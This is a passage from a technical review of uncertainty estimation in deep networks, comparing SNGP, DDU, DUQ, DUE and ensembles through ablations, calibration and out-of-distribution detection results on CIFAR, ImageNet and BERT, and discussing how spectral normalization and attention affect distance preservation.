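The calibration gain also disappeared on corrupted ImageNet images, where the calibration error was 0.050 for the SNGP ensemble and 0.047 for the plain one. Fortuin and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.044 for an ensemble of four HetSNGP networks and an accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 44.9% for the plain ensemble. They had too little computing time to repeat the experiment, so these small differences may be due to chance.

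These experiments support using both approaches together when the extra computation is acceptable. They don't directly answer the objection by Postels and colleagues, because calibration error and OOD detection don't measure how well uncertainty ranks errors.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would compare softmax entropy, feature density and a combination of the two on the same trained residual networks, with the combination rule fixed in advance on familiar data. Researchers could then test SNGP output layers and ensembles with the same architecture. Each density method should first match its published results for novelty detection, so that a faulty implementation is not mistaken for evidence against the idea.

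Evaluations should also report results for detecting errors and detecting novelty separately. For errors, they should compare images with the same corruption at the same severity, because a score can do well on pooled images just by detecting the corruption. If density combined with entropy ranked errors better than entropy alone in such comparisons, density would contain extra information about the risk of error. If it improved only the detection of new classes, Postels and colleagues would be right about errors, but density would still be useful for detecting novel inputs.

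A third test would mix familiar inputs, corrupted inputs and inputs from new classes in realistic proportions, and count every answer on a new class as an error. A system that passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor receives this mixture, and the best score for it may depend on how common new classes are. A final test would compare ensembles whose members share one feature extractor with ensembles whose members each learn their own, to measure how much uncertainty about the features matters.

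## Which ingredient produces the gains

SNGP and DDU both rely on residual connections and spectral normalization. SNGP adds a GP output layer, while DDU keeps the softmax layer and adds a density score after training. Their developers credit different ingredients. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a well-constrained feature extractor makes a special output layer unnecessary. But when Liu and colleagues removed SNGP's components one at a time, they found that most of its gain on images came from the output layer and little came from spectral normalization.

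### Removing one component of SNGP at a time

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the same Wide ResNet, ten times each. The AUROCs below are for detecting SVHN house numbers, using the highest softmax probability as the score. The calibration errors (ECE) are for corrupted images.

| Spectral normalization | Output layer | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
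|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Linear | 0.946 | 0.153 | 0.799 | 0.258 |
| Yes | Linear | 0.945 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.268 |
| No | GP | 0.964 | 0.100 | 0.835 | 0.059 |
| Yes | GP (full SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.099 | 0.846 | 0.060 |

Adding the GP layer to the plain network raised the AUROC by 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.036 on CIFAR-100. It also cut the calibration error by about a third on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalization alone changed the AUROC by only 0.001. Adding it to a network with the GP layer lowered the AUROC by 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.011 on CIFAR-100. The paper's table nevertheless marks the 0.960 of full SNGP, which uses both, as the best single-network result on CIFAR-10.

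The CIFAR-100 figures do not rule out a real benefit, because each has a reported spread of about 0.02. If these spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the 95% interval for the effect of normalization in SNGP is about −0.008 to +0.030. Normalization could then account for more than half of SNGP's total gain of 0.047, or for none of it. On CIFAR-10, the interval is narrower, from −0.009 to +0.001, which rules out a useful gain on that test. When the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR dataset, normalization changed SNGP's AUROC by at most 0.001.

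On ImageNet, where Liu and colleagues measured calibration but not OOD detection, the GP layer again had the larger effect. It lowered a ResNet-50's calibration error on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.049, and adding normalization lowered the error only slightly more, to 0.045. Normalization alone lowered the error on corrupted images to 0.074 but raised it on clean images from 0.032 to 0.079. Normalization may have made the network less confident on all images, which would help only where the network was overconfident.

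Normalization mattered more in the two-dimensional experiments, where a network with the GP layer alone was still confident far from the data. Both ingredients also helped in BERT, a language model.

The image results don't show that preserving distances is unnecessary. All four versions of the Wide ResNet have residual connections, which may already preserve distances well enough. The bound on the weight norms may also have been too loose to have any effect. For example, if the bound is 6 and no norm exceeds 5 during training, the networks with and without normalization are identical.

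The results also don't show that the GP layer helps by measuring distance. Its cosine features are bounded, which limits how large a class score can become for given output weights, while a linear layer has no such limit. The GP layer also has an amplitude tuned on held-out data, and it changes how the feature extractor trains. Testing the same cosine layer without its variance correction would help separate these effects.

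Such gains may not carry over to other datasets. Liu and colleagues also tested IsoMax+, another output layer, which compares each input's features, rescaled to a standard length, with one prototype per class and uses no spectral normalization. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.902 for SNGP. When trained on CIFAR-100, it did worse than the plain network at detecting both sets of unfamiliar images.

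### The contribution of residual connections

Charpentier and colleagues compared extractors with no residual connections, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. Each extractor fed either DUE's GP or NatPN's density model. They used validation data to choose the spectral normalization bounds, settling on 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, although the theory requires bounds below 1.

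Charpentier and colleagues first trained small networks on two clusters of points in a plane. The clusters differed in x1 but had the same centre in x2, so x2 was irrelevant to the label. Without residual connections, the extractor collapsed. Residual connections largely prevented this, and networks with a loose bound behaved much like networks with residual connections alone. They therefore attribute most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections.

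The running example suggests why residual connections might be enough. An ordinary layer that multiplies x2 by a weight w2 erases x2 when weight decay shrinks w2 to zero. A residual block returns x2 + w2·x2, so when w2 shrinks to zero, x2 passes through unchanged and the novel input (1, 100) stays 100 units from (1, 0). The block would erase x2 only if it learned w2 = −1. Weight decay counteracts this by pulling w2 toward zero, and fitting the two training points does not push w2 toward −1. A later layer that reduces the number of dimensions could still discard x2.

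The Dirty-MNIST results are consistent with this explanation. In the DDU paper, a ResNet-18 with both residual connections and normalization separated clothing from digits. Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the test without normalization, and a ResNet-18 did equally well. The residual architecture was therefore enough for this easy task.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on DenseNet-121, which joins each layer's output to its input instead of adding the two. Joining cannot shrink the distance between two inputs because each input remains part of the result, so the lower bound on distances within a block of such layers needs no limit on the weights. The guarantee ends between blocks, where the network compresses its features.

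On images, Charpentier and colleagues tested OOD detection but did not measure collapse directly. Combining residual connections with normalization improved detection in some tests on simple tasks, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images.

The constraint also made predictions worse on shifted data. In one test, Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on grey digits and then coloured the test digits by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. Keeping colour in the features can help a network detect that these digits are unusual. But colour doesn't determine which digit is shown, and a classifier trained only on grey digits can't have learned to ignore it. A stronger constraint can therefore improve novelty detection while lowering accuracy.

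The training procedure also mattered for NatPN. Charpentier and colleagues either trained the extractor and density model together or froze a trained extractor and fitted only the density model. On CIFAR-100, the density's average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 0.639 with joint training and 0.535 with the frozen extractor. For DUE, the averages were almost equal (0.747 and 0.748). DDU also fits its density after training, but it uses Gaussians, which are easier to fit than NatPN's flow, so NatPN's result doesn't imply that DDU would gain as much from joint training.

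### Making the constraint stronger

If a constraint improves uncertainty, strengthening it should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this in their experiment with rotated digits by computing, for each method, the correlation between constraint strength and the rAULC, their measure of error ranking.

| Method | What they varied | Stronger constraint | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
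|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Weight of the gradient penalty | Higher value | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Bound on the spectral norm | Lower value | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Bound on the spectral norm | Lower value | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Weight of the reconstruction error | Higher value | 0.76 | 0.96 |

In DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with worse error ranking, while in MIR, more weight on reconstruction went with better ranking. The signs for DDU and SNGP are harder to interpret because Postels and colleagues don't specify whether they used the bound itself or reversed it to represent strength. If they used the bound itself, SNGP did better with looser constraints and DDU with tighter ones. If they reversed it, the opposite is true. Either way, tightening the same kind of constraint went with better results in one method and worse results in the other.

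These two correlations may also be due to chance. Postels and colleagues list 11 candidate bounds for each method. With 11 values, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.60 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither does.

The test is less relevant to SNGP and DDU as designed, because its network had three ordinary hidden layers of 100 units and no residual connections. Without those connections, nothing stops distances from shrinking, and a tighter bound could make unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish. The experiment shows that the constraint doesn't reliably help on its own, but it doesn't test the constraint with residual connections, as the theory recommends.

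Choosing the regularization strength by validation loss on familiar data can remove the ingredient under test, because that loss reflects any harm to classification but not any improvement in novelty detection. Postels and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest validation loss, and for DUQ the best gradient penalty weight was zero on both digits and CIFAR-10. Their DUQ network for CIFAR-10 therefore had no gradient penalty, although the original DUQ experiments had shown that the penalty improves the detection of house numbers but lowers accuracy somewhat.

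The same penalty had the opposite effect when Liu and colleagues combined it with SNGP's GP layer instead of DUQ's class centres. Adding the penalty lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.964 to 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.777 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it also raised the calibration error on corrupted images from 0.059 to 0.269. The penalty therefore cancelled the benefit of the GP layer, which shows that removing a component from one method does not reveal what it would do in another.

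### Changing the score

The choice of uncertainty score can reverse a comparison between methods. The results below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Liu and colleagues reported those for the highest softmax probability and the Dempster–Shafer score, and Mukhoti and colleagues reported the rest.

| Method | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Softmax entropy | 0.944 |
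| Plain network | Highest softmax probability | 0.946 |
| SNGP | Entropy of the prediction | 0.940 |
| SNGP | Highest softmax probability | 0.960 |
| SNGP | Dempster–Shafer | 0.984 |
| DDU | Feature density | 0.979 |

DDU leads SNGP by 0.039 if SNGP uses entropy, but trails it by 0.005 if SNGP uses the Dempster–Shafer score. The 0.039 gap comes from a single set of experiments, but the methods differ there in both the output layer and the score, so it does not isolate the effect of either. The 0.005 gap is too small to rank the methods because two different groups trained the networks. Implementation can matter even more, since SNGP with the Dempster–Shafer score led DDU by 0.262 when Postels and colleagues trained both methods themselves.

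For K classes, the Dempster–Shafer score is

K / (K + Σ e^(logit)),

where the sum runs over the classes. It is high when all the logits are small. Suppose a familiar but ambiguous image has logits of 8 for two of ten classes and 0 for the others, while an unfamiliar image has a logit of 2.2 for one class and 0 for the others. The highest softmax probability is about 50% for both images, so it cannot distinguish them. The Dempster–Shafer score is 0.002 for the ambiguous image and 0.36 for the unfamiliar one.

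This advantage depends on unfamiliar images having small logits. A GP layer encourages this, since its logits tend towards zero far from the data, but a linear layer does not. The DDU paper reports results for a plain network with the energy score, which ranks images in the same order as the Dempster–Shafer score because both depend on the same sum of exponentials. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.946 for house numbers, hardly better than the 0.944 for entropy. With SNGP, switching from the highest softmax probability to Dempster–Shafer raised the AUROC by 0.024. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that the score helps mainly in combination with the GP layer.

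The choice of score can also change which network looks better at detecting unfamiliar images, even within one set of experiments. NatPN produces both class probabilities and a density-based pseudo-count. Charpentier and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets. A ResNet-18 did better than a ResNet-50 when the score was the entropy of the class probabilities (0.875 against 0.850), but worse when it was the pseudo-count (0.818 against 0.891).

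### An experiment that would separate the ingredients

Researchers could test which ingredient matters by taking one architecture and switching residual connections, spectral normalization and the GP layer on and off independently. This gives eight versions of the network, all trained in the same way. Each trained network can provide several uncertainty scores with little extra computation, but the main comparison should use one score, chosen in advance, that works for all eight. Charpentier and colleagues came close to this design for the extractor but did not include normalization without residual connections.

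The experiment should also test several bounds, including some below 1, instead of only the one with the best accuracy on familiar images. The researchers should record the spectral norms that the weights reach without normalization. Otherwise, finding no difference could simply mean that the bound never took effect.

Comparing versions also requires enough runs to detect a small difference. If the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against house numbers has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 requires about 64 runs of each version. On CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation is about 0.005, six runs of each would be enough.

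Finally, the experiment needs a direct measure of collapse. One option is to find the distance in feature space from each unfamiliar image, and from each new image of a familiar class, to its nearest training image. The measure would be the share of unfamiliar images whose distance is below the median for the new familiar images. This share is about 50% if the features of the two groups are completely mixed and near zero if they are well separated. Rescaling all the features does not affect it, which matters because spectral normalization can change their overall scale.

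A low share would show that distances still distinguish unfamiliar images. A high share could occur even if the features kept the information, as in the earlier example with the features (x1, 0.0001·x2), where the novel input is very close to a familiar one although the features retain x2. The researchers could also train a separate classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using only their features. If the classifier could separate them when distance could not, the extractor would have kept the information, and a better score might recover it. If normalization raised the AUROC without changing the share or the classifier's accuracy, its benefit would have to come from something other than reduced feature collapse.

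## Whether the methods hold up with more data and more classes

Most of the results come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each and at most 100 classes. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Training on more data can lower a model's uncertainty even in regions the data doesn't cover. Adding classes can also require more memory, or more examples per class, than are available.

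### Density and the amount of data

Adding training data should lower epistemic uncertainty near the new data but not elsewhere, and should leave aleatoric uncertainty about the same. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by training DDU on growing subsets of Dirty-MNIST. As the subsets grew, the feature density of test images rose while their softmax entropy stayed about level, as expected.

The rise in density is weaker evidence than it looks. A probability density integrates to 1, so it reflects the share of the training data near a point, not the number of examples there. In the two-class example used to explain DDU, the density at the centre of class B is 0.080 whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. Adding a third, equally common class far from the other two lowers this density to 0.053, even if the number of B examples stays the same. DIP-EDL avoids this problem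 by multiplying the density by the number of training examples.

Better covariance estimates could also explain the rise. Suppose a class has 640 Gaussian features. If its covariance is estimated from 700 examples, a new example of the class has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of about 7,700. With 5,000 examples, this falls to about 730, close to the true value of 640. The density of familiar images rises simply because the Gaussian fits better. A fuller test would check that the density of unfamiliar images stays low as the training set grows.

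Active learning tests whether a score can choose useful data to label next. The 2026 benchmark in *probly* includes this test on three datasets: handwritten letters described by numerical measurements, synthetic points and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, each method started with 1,000 labelled images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The table shows the mean accuracy over all rounds. Margin selection picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities.

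| Network and selection score | Letters (26 classes) | Synthetic points (5 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random selection | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| DDU, softmax entropy | 0.956 | 0.839 | 0.819 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| SNGP, disagreement between samples | 0.286 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
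| Ensemble of ten, disagreement | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

DDU's density score never beat its other score, and on the synthetic points it did much worse than a plain network with randomly chosen examples. By contrast, DDU did well on pools full of ambiguous digits. *probly* suggests that inputs near the boundary between classes are especially informative, and a density score isn't designed to pick them out. Ensemble disagreement also did worse than random selection on the synthetic points, so the problem isn't specific to density. The network for the letters and synthetic points also had two ordinary hidden layers and no residual connections, so nothing stopped it from shrinking distances.

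DUQ and SNGP failed on the letters for a different reason. Their average accuracies were 20% and 29%, while a plain network reached 93% with random examples, which indicates that their training went wrong. The letters dataset has the most classes of the three, but it also differs in other ways, and settings that suit images may not suit it.

### Why SNGP's variance can shrink everywhere

In an exact GP, the variance in an empty region stays high no matter how many training points lie elsewhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that SNGP loses this property because enough data removes the uncertainty in all its output weights.

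In regression, SNGP's variance for an input with random-feature vector φ is

variance = φᵀ (I + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ)⁻¹ φ,

where the sum runs over the N training points. Let Nλ be the smallest eigenvalue of this sum, which measures how much the data reveal about the weights in the direction they cover least. If φ has length 1, then

variance ≤ 1 / (Nλ + 1).

When more data come from the same distribution, N grows and λ stays roughly constant. For λ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.91 with 1,000 training points and 0.01 with 1,000,000. The bound applies to every input, including those far from all the training data.

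This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who argue that SNGP's variance approaches its maximum far from the data because the kernel values between a distant input and the training points approach zero. These values do approach zero for the exact kernel, but with 1,024 random features they are typically off by about 0.03, and the errors add up. A single distant training point removes only about 0.1% (0.03²) of the variance, however often it is repeated. But 1,024 distant points whose random-feature vectors are at right angles to one another would together remove almost all of the variance if each occurred many times in the training set.

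We can't tell from the bound how large a dataset must be for this to matter. The eigenvalues of the average matrix φφᵀ add up to 1, so with 1,024 features λ can be at most about 0.001. λ can be far smaller if the training features barely cover some directions. For λ = 0.00000001, the bound is still 0.99 with a million points. The bound also falls more slowly in classification, because each example is weighted by p(1 − p). If the model gives every example a probability of 98%, the bound for λ = 0.0001 and a million points is 0.34 instead of 0.01.

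Even when the variance shrinks, it may rank inputs correctly. Suppose a familiar input lies in a well-covered direction with eigenvalue 0.1N, and an unfamiliar input lies in a poorly covered one with eigenvalue 0.0001N. With 1,000 training points, their variances are 0.01 and 0.91. With a million, they are 0.00001 and 0.01. The unfamiliar input still has the higher variance, so the AUROC need not fall. But its variance is now the same as the familiar input's was with 1,000 points, so a threshold chosen with 1,000 points would miss it. A variance of 0.01 also has almost no effect on SNGP's confidence, because SNGP then divides the class scores by only 1.002.

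Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a regression problem with one input variable and two groups of training points separated by a gap. With 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, it was as low in the gap as on the data. DUE, with 20 inducing points, had similar uncertainty in the gap at both dataset sizes. An ensemble of ten networks still had some uncertainty in the gap with a million points, but its uncertainty did not return to a fixed prior level.

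Liu and colleagues used the same kind of problem to show a weakness of inducing points. Their random-feature GP closely followed an exact GP, apart from small ripples. A GP with inducing points did not return to its prior in the gap or at the outer edges, and its predictions there depended on where the inducing points lay. Liu and colleagues say a more modern inducing-point GP might fix this, and they don't claim that random features are better in general.

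These two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset small enough for an exact GP, where random features work well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues kept the number of random features fixed and made the dataset a thousand times larger. Their experiment is therefore more relevant to large datasets, although it has only one input variable and doesn't show how quickly the variance shrinks in an image network.

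Increasing the number of random features along with the data would delay the problem, but inverting the precision matrix takes about eight times as long when the number of features doubles. For endless streams of data, Liu and colleagues suggest a moving average of the precision matrix, which gradually reduces the weight of old batches. This keeps the variance from shrinking, but the variance also no longer depends on the amount of data. The weight of the initial identity matrix decays too, so the scale of the variance comes to depend on the batch size. In regression with batches of 128 and λ = 0.0001, the variance could reach about 78, compared with a prior variance of 1.

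### What a thousand classes require

DUQ's one-against-all loss becomes more imbalanced as classes are added. With 1,000 classes, each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999. This imbalance may be one reason DUQ was already hard to train on CIFAR-100.

All four main methods also have at least one matrix per class in their basic form. The table shows how many numbers these matrices would contain for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. The counts hold if DUQ uses 512 coordinates per centroid, as in *probly*, and DUE uses one inducing point per class, as on CIFAR-10.

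| Method | Matrix for each class | Size | Total for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Weights that map features to the centroid space | 512 × 2,048 | 1.0 billion |
| SNGP | Covariance of the output weights | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.0 billion |
| DUE | Covariance of the values at the inducing points | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1.0 billion |
| DDU | Covariance of the features | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.2 billion |

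A ResNet-50 itself has only about 25 million weights. A billion entries at four bytes each take up about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone but not for a data centre.

SNGP can avoid most of this overhead by using one covariance matrix for all classes. The regression formula above gives such a matrix because it doesn't include the class probabilities. However, the variance is then the same for every class, so SNGP divides every class score by the same number. This can make a prediction less confident, but it can't change which class ranks first. DUE could use fewer inducing points than classes, but some classes would then have no inducing point near them, and their images might look novel.

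For DDU, having too few images per class is a bigger problem than memory. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so each class's estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in nearly 770 of the 2,048 feature directions and, as on CIFAR-100, cannot be inverted.

The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but this can distort the score. Suppose every feature has a true variance of 1 and the constant is 0.01. In the 770 empty directions, the estimated variance is then 0.01, while new images of the class have a variance of 1. Those directions add about 77,000 to the squared distance of an ordinary new image, which would total 2,048 under the true covariance. The score would then depend mainly on directions about which the class's training images provide no information.

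ImageNet has too few images per class for DDU to estimate separate covariance matrices. Its 1.28 million images are more than enough to estimate a single matrix shared by all classes, but on CIFAR-10, a shared matrix was much worse than separate ones at detecting the similar photographs in CIFAR-100. Another option is to estimate only the variance of each feature within each class, which needs little data but ignores correlations between features.

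Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that variational GPs and Gaussian mixtures were both too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. This no longer holds for Gaussian mixtures, since both Mukhoti and colleagues and *probly* have run DDU on ImageNet, though being able to run it doesn't mean the Gaussians fit well.

### SNGP and DDU on ImageNet

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SNGP improved calibration on both corrupted and clean ImageNet images. On clean images, the GP layer lowered a ResNet-50's calibration error from 0.032 to 0.017, and adding spectral normalization lowered it to 0.013. An ensemble of plain networks had an error of 0.017. On corrupted images, a single SNGP network was about as well calibrated as the ensemble but less accurate, classifying 41.1% of the images correctly compared with the ensemble's 44.9%.

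These results don't show that SNGP's variance is still informative with 1.28 million training images. Calibration error depends on the final probabilities, which mostly follow the mean scores, and Liu and colleagues tune the GP's amplitude on held-out familiar images. Calibration can therefore be good even if the variance has become too small to matter. Scoring unfamiliar images by their variance alone would be a more direct test.

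Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000, and report that feature density detected these unfamiliar images better than softmax entropy did. However, ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 had assigned to a familiar class with high confidence. This puts softmax scores at a disadvantage, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar images not selected this way.

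### A broader comparison

The benchmark in *probly* runs the same methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using unfamiliar images that don't have this selection problem. It uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for another 20 epochs with each method for ImageNet.

In the table, the similar images for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100, and the dissimilar ones from four datasets that include house numbers and textures. For ImageNet, the similar images come from SSB-hard, which contains classes easily confused with the familiar ones, and NINCO, whose creators checked every image to make sure it showed no familiar class. The dissimilar images show textures or come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. All figures are AUROCs averaged over three runs.

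| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Plain network with temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten output layers on one extractor | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
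| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble on similar images and slightly exceeded it on dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, it beat the plain network on dissimilar images but scored 0.096 lower on similar ones. The shortage of images per class could explain the lower score, because separating similar classes requires an accurate covariance for each. *probly* fits a Gaussian to each class but does not specify how it makes the covariance matrices invertible.

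Feature collapse is another possible explanation. The original ResNet-50 learned its features without spectral normalization, and 20 more epochs of training may not restore differences that it had already removed. Refitting the density on the same features with a shared covariance matrix would help distinguish the two explanations. If the AUROC for similar images rose sharply, the cause would be the Gaussians rather than the features.

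SNGP did worse than the plain network in all four columns, which conflicts with the gains Liu and colleagues reported on CIFAR. The two studies used different scores. *probly* draws 100 samples of the class scores from SNGP's GP and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree. This measure depends heavily on the variance, but SNGP's confidence declines away from the data mostly because of the mean. Liu and colleagues used the highest softmax probability and the Dempster–Shafer score, which depend directly on the mean.

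A further test in *probly* suggests that SNGP's samples differ little from one another. The test used a disagreement score that is zero whenever all the samples favour the same class. With this score, SNGP's AUROCs on the four unfamiliar ImageNet datasets were between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. *probly* attributes such results to samples that rarely disagree about the most likely class, even for unfamiliar images. One would expect this if the variance had shrunk everywhere. But the same score also did poorly on CIFAR-10 (0.56 to 0.58), which has far fewer training images, so ImageNet's size can't be the whole explanation.

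The row for ten output layers on one extractor is relevant to whether ensembles need several sets of features. On CIFAR-10, such an ensemble was no better than chance, while ten complete networks reached 0.901 and 0.928. But this comparison exaggerates the importance of separate features. Training a linear output layer on a fixed extractor has no separate local optima, so ten layers trained on the same data tend towards the same solution and make similar predictions. Output layers trained on different subsets of the data would be a fairer comparison.

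*probly* also tested selective prediction on ImageNet. It scored each method by its accuracy on the accepted cases, averaged over rejection rates from zero towards 100%. The ensemble scored 0.935, DDU 0.928, the plain network 0.927 and SNGP 0.892. DDU used softmax entropy for this test, so its score is not evidence that density can identify errors, but it does show that adding spectral normalization to a trained ResNet-50 doesn't necessarily harm its predictions. SNGP's lower score could come from lower accuracy, a poorer ranking of its errors or both.

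The choice of score also affected the ensemble's results. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks but records the lowest and highest probability they give each class. It then measures uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy compatible with those ranges. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 for similar images and from 0.820 to 0.828 for dissimilar ones, without more training.

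The ensemble performed better, but training it took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 for a single ImageNet model. Its ten networks started from the same trained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. Networks trained from scratch might disagree more usefully, but training them would take much longer.

*probly* recommends deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU for those who also need efficiency. The CIFAR-10 results support this advice more strongly than the ImageNet results do. On ImageNet, a plain network with temperature scaling was much better than DDU at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data (0.788 against 0.681), and about equally good at detecting dissimilar ones. It did worse at selective prediction (0.914), but a user can use the original probabilities for that task and the rescaled ones only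 to detect unfamiliar images.

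## Whether the methods carry over to large pretrained models

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned its features from the same dataset that defined which inputs were familiar. Large models instead learn most of their features in pretraining, on a huge and varied collection of images or text. Developers then use the model as it is or fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Most of these models are Transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the input.

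Attention breaks the distance-preservation guarantee that spectral normalization gives for residual networks, and pretraining makes it hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar. However, a network pretrained on varied data may already have features that distinguish many inputs absent from its later task.

### Attention breaks the distance guarantee

Liu and colleagues apply a distance bound to both ResNets and Transformers. The bound requires the learned part g of each block x + g(x) to multiply distances by at most α, where α < 1. In half of a Transformer's blocks, g is an attention layer.

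A Transformer for text represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. For each token, attention takes the inner product of its vector with every token's vector, turns the results into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the vectors. Trained matrices multiply the vectors before the inner products and the averaging. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation can stretch distances by an arbitrarily large factor if its inputs are unbounded. The inner products multiply inputs by one another, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the vectors, even when the trained matrices have small entries.

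The lower bound can fail too. Suppose a text has three tokens, each represented by one number. The attention layer's learned weights all have size 0.95, which spectral normalization with a bound of 0.95 would accept, and the weight that multiplies the average is negative. The block then maps (0, 10, −10) to (0, 0.5, −0.5), and (9.5, 10, −10) to about (0.006, 0.505, −0.5). The inputs are 9.5 apart, but their features are about 0.008 apart. The residual bound with α = 0.95 would guarantee a distance of at least 0.475.

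The features are nearly the same because the first token's weights change with its value. When its value is 0, all three tokens get equal weight, their average is 0, and the token stays at 0. When its value is 9.5, almost all the weight falls on the two positive tokens, mainly the one at 10. The block then subtracts about 9.5, which leaves the token near 0.

Real Transformers use layer normalization to keep their vectors in a bounded range. It shifts and rescales each token's vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Within this range, attention can stretch distances only by a finite factor, though this factor may be large. But layer normalization also removes differences between vectors, for example by turning both (1, −1) and (10, −10) into (1, −1). BERT, a language model from 2018, applies it after each residual addition.

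Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention that does have a bound, but using it in an existing model would require repeating the pretraining. Adding spectral normalization after pretraining can also disrupt the model. If a pretrained matrix has a spectral norm of 10, enforcing a bound of 0.95 shrinks all its entries to less than a tenth of their size, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Most work therefore leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a density model or a new output layer.

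### SNGP on BERT

The 2020 conference paper on SNGP includes a test on BERT, fine-tuned to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance. The dataset, CLINC, also contains out-of-scope requests that match none of the intents. The table shows how well each version separated these from the rest.

| Model | AUROC for out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.897 |
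| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 |
| GP output layer only | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 |

Here, combining normalization with the GP layer raised the AUROC by 0.072, about the sum of the gains from normalization alone (0.025) and the GP layer alone (0.044). On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adding normalization to the GP layer gave no further improvement.

The residual-network theorem cannot explain this gain, because BERT contains attention and layer normalization. Spectral normalization may still have kept useful differences between inputs, or it may have helped by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the features. Measuring feature distances before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from one dataset and a model with about 110 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

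CLINC suits the method because the 150 intents define clearly what is familiar. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list.

### Pretrained image models

The largest early gains on images came from pretraining itself. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. Using the Mahalanobis distance as the score, they detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC above 0.96, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. SNGP on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch had reached 0.798 on this pair.

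This Transformer had no constraint to preserve distances, so the gain is not evidence for spectral normalization. It probably comes from the pretraining data. ImageNet-21k contains many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the model could have learned to distinguish the supposedly unfamiliar images before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can undo some of this benefit. For example, training DINOv2 on narrow sets of labels made its features less useful for detecting images from other domains.

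*Plex*, by Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), extended large pretrained models for images and text and reported gains on a wide range of reliability tests. But it combined changes to the output layer with a compute-efficient form of ensembling, so its overall gains don't show how much distance awareness contributed.

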